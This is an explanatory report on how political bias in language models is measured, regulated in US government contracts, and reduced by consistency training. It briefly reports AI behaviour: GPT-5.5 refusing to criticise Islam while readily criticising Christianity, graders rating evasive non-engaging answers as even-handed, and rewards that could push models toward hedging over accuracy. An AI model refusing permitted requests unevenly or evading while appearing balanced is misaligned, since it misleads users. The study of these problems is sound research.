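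### How OpenAI and Anthropic score bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. A grader, OpenAI's own GPT-5 Thinking, scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

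- dismissing the user's view in political terms, beyond disagreeing about facts
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without good reason

Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Strongly charged liberal questions reduced the answers' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT's answers show any sign of political bias. That figure is a poor guide to political conversations, because most conversations are about something else. If only one answer in 1,000 were political, as many as a tenth of those could be biased.

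A correct report of the economists' vote on rent freezes should mostly pass this test, because the model may disagree with the user about facts and a view attributed to economists is not the model's own opinion. But a grader that considers the effect on housing supply an open question might mark the report down under the rule about one-sided coverage. A recommendation against the freeze would probably lose points for expressing a political opinion.

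The five faults do not include inaccuracy, so a model could misstate the economists' views in a balanced tone and still score well. In *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, Edwards (2025) similarly argues that OpenAI never defines bias and mainly tests how ChatGPT speaks.

Anthropic tests models with pairs of requests, such as one about health care from a Democratic perspective and one from a Republican perspective. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the answers. To count as even-handed, a model must give both requests similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The grader also records how often answers acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses.

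Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent on even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 per cent. Anthropic treats these four scores as similar. GPT-5 scored 89 per cent and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46 per cent of its answers.

The requirement for similar strength of evidence could penalise accuracy. Suppose one user asks for research showing that a rent freeze makes affordable housing more available, and another asks for research showing that it doesn't. If the research mostly supports the economists who doubt the freeze, an accurate model will have much more evidence to offer the second user, and it could score lower than a model that padded the weaker case. The requirement makes more sense for persuasive essays, where both users want the best available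 argument rather than an assessment.

Graders can also overlook evasion. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as an alternative grader, sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded neutral but did not engage with the request. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92 per cent of even-handedness ratings, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar exercise. High agreement makes the test repeatable, but the two models could agree because they judge balance in the same way. Anthropic notes that political bias has no agreed definition.

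### Truth and neutrality in US government contracts

The United States government has made similar aims a condition for the language models it buys. On 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Trump, 2025) ordered federal agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. The order does not cover models that companies sell to the public.

Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A company can meet this last condition by disclosing documents such as its instructions to the model.

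The two principles often agree. In one of the order's examples, an image model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, which made the pictures both inaccurate and ideological. But the principles can conflict when research supports a conclusion that one side dislikes. If an official asks why black applicants get fewer job interviews than white ones, a truthful answer would mention that in many experiments with matched fictitious applications, employers have responded less often to names that sound black. A company might fear that an agency would call this answer DEI, because the order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts of DEI.

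In December 2025, Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply Trump's order. His guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), restated the neutrality principle without the reference to DEI. Axios, in *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), observed that "woke" appeared only in the title of the order and that the guidance read more like rules for high-risk contracts.

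Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must obtain basic documents about each model and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. For some uses, they may also ask for the results of bias tests, including tests with paired political prompts. In those cases they may also ask for the developer's instructions on questions where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Vought did not say which principle takes priority when they conflict. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

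The conflict is sharper in a contract clause from May 2026. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) prohibits default answers that "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Unlike Trump's order, which prohibited developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements, the clause applies whatever the developer intended. Read literally, it would stop a model from reporting that most economists doubt the benefits of a rent freeze, because that disadvantages the view that a freeze would make housing more available. Yet the clause also requires factual and accurate answers. The department can withhold payment from a contractor that fails to fix a breach.

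Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to similar language in a draft clause from the General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, called the standards vague and said that models could not guarantee perfect accuracy, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026, *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性*).

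The agency conceded much of the wording. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the version issued in the autumn mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have models answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty, which puts truth-seeking first. However, the government may still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time, so much will depend on how officials design the tests. Some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

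The Pentagon has kept the original principles. In a memo dated 20 October 2026, it told purchasing officials that compliance was mandatory and gave them contract templates to adapt (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A company that sells the same model to several agencies may therefore have to meet different standards of neutrality.

### Consistency training

Developers could train models to treat the two sides alike instead of writing better rules. Phan, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (May 2026). They begin with cases in which a model handles matching requests differently. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it wrote a long list of harms, but when they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique. A user who saw only one of these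 answers might not notice any bias.

The researchers measure sentiment consistency, which is how similar a model's tone and framing are when it writes about matching subjects on the left and right, such as socialism and capitalism. They also measure helpfulness consistency, which is how directly and substantively the model answers. They need both measures because a model could look balanced by hedging everything, or look helpful by writing one-sided propaganda for whoever asks.

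They trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, on about 500 prompts for each measure. For every topic in the sentiment set, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning sample answer. It then placed the trained model's answers on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), with the highest reward for 3, the midpoint. For these prompts the reward was

reward = reward for balanced framing × reward for helpfulness

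The researchers multiply the two parts of the score, so a useless answer scores zero no matter how balanced it is. They graded the final results with a different model, GPT-5.5.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
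| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The trained model's even-handedness rose from 82 to 98 per cent on Anthropic's paired requests, which use quite different wording. Grok 4.3 scored 53 per cent on the same requests, although the older Grok 4 had scored 96 per cent in Anthropic's own test. The training also made Qwen's policy preferences more centrist and brought it closer to valuing the lives of people from different racial groups equally when it was forced to choose between them.

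Instructions alone achieved much less than training. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, sentiment consistency rose, but helpfulness consistency fell by about as much. Telling a model to be balanced apparently makes it hedge, while training can reward it for being both balanced and substantive.

None of these measures checks whether an answer about a policy's effects is correct. Phan and colleagues argue that the training changes only what the left and right dispute and leaves consensus positions alone, but that depends on the two sample answers. If both accept that most economists doubt the benefits of a rent freeze, a midpoint answer will include that fact, but if the left-leaning sample disputes it, the midpoint will fall between the economists and their critics.

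Suppose a balanced answer scores 1 for framing and an answer one step to either side scores 0.5, while a helpful answer scores 1 for helpfulness and an evasive one scores 0.2. A helpful report of the economists' view that the grader places at 4, one step to the right, then scores 0.5 overall. An evasive answer at the midpoint scores 0.2, so the method does discourage evasion. But a helpful answer that presents the effect on supply as an open question scores 1, so training would push the model toward that answer.

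The researchers acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue "is not necessarily the consensus position". They also warn that if the sample answers favor one side, the model will learn a skewed standard of balance. Their 50 test pairs come from American and other Western politics, and the method covers single answers rather than long conversations.

One proposal is for model developers to aim instead for the preferences of a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people deliberate and recommend policies. That would be a better target than the midpoint for questions such as how to weigh the interests of current tenants against those of future ones. Developers would do better to reward answers that match the research when the question is how a rent freeze affects housing supply.
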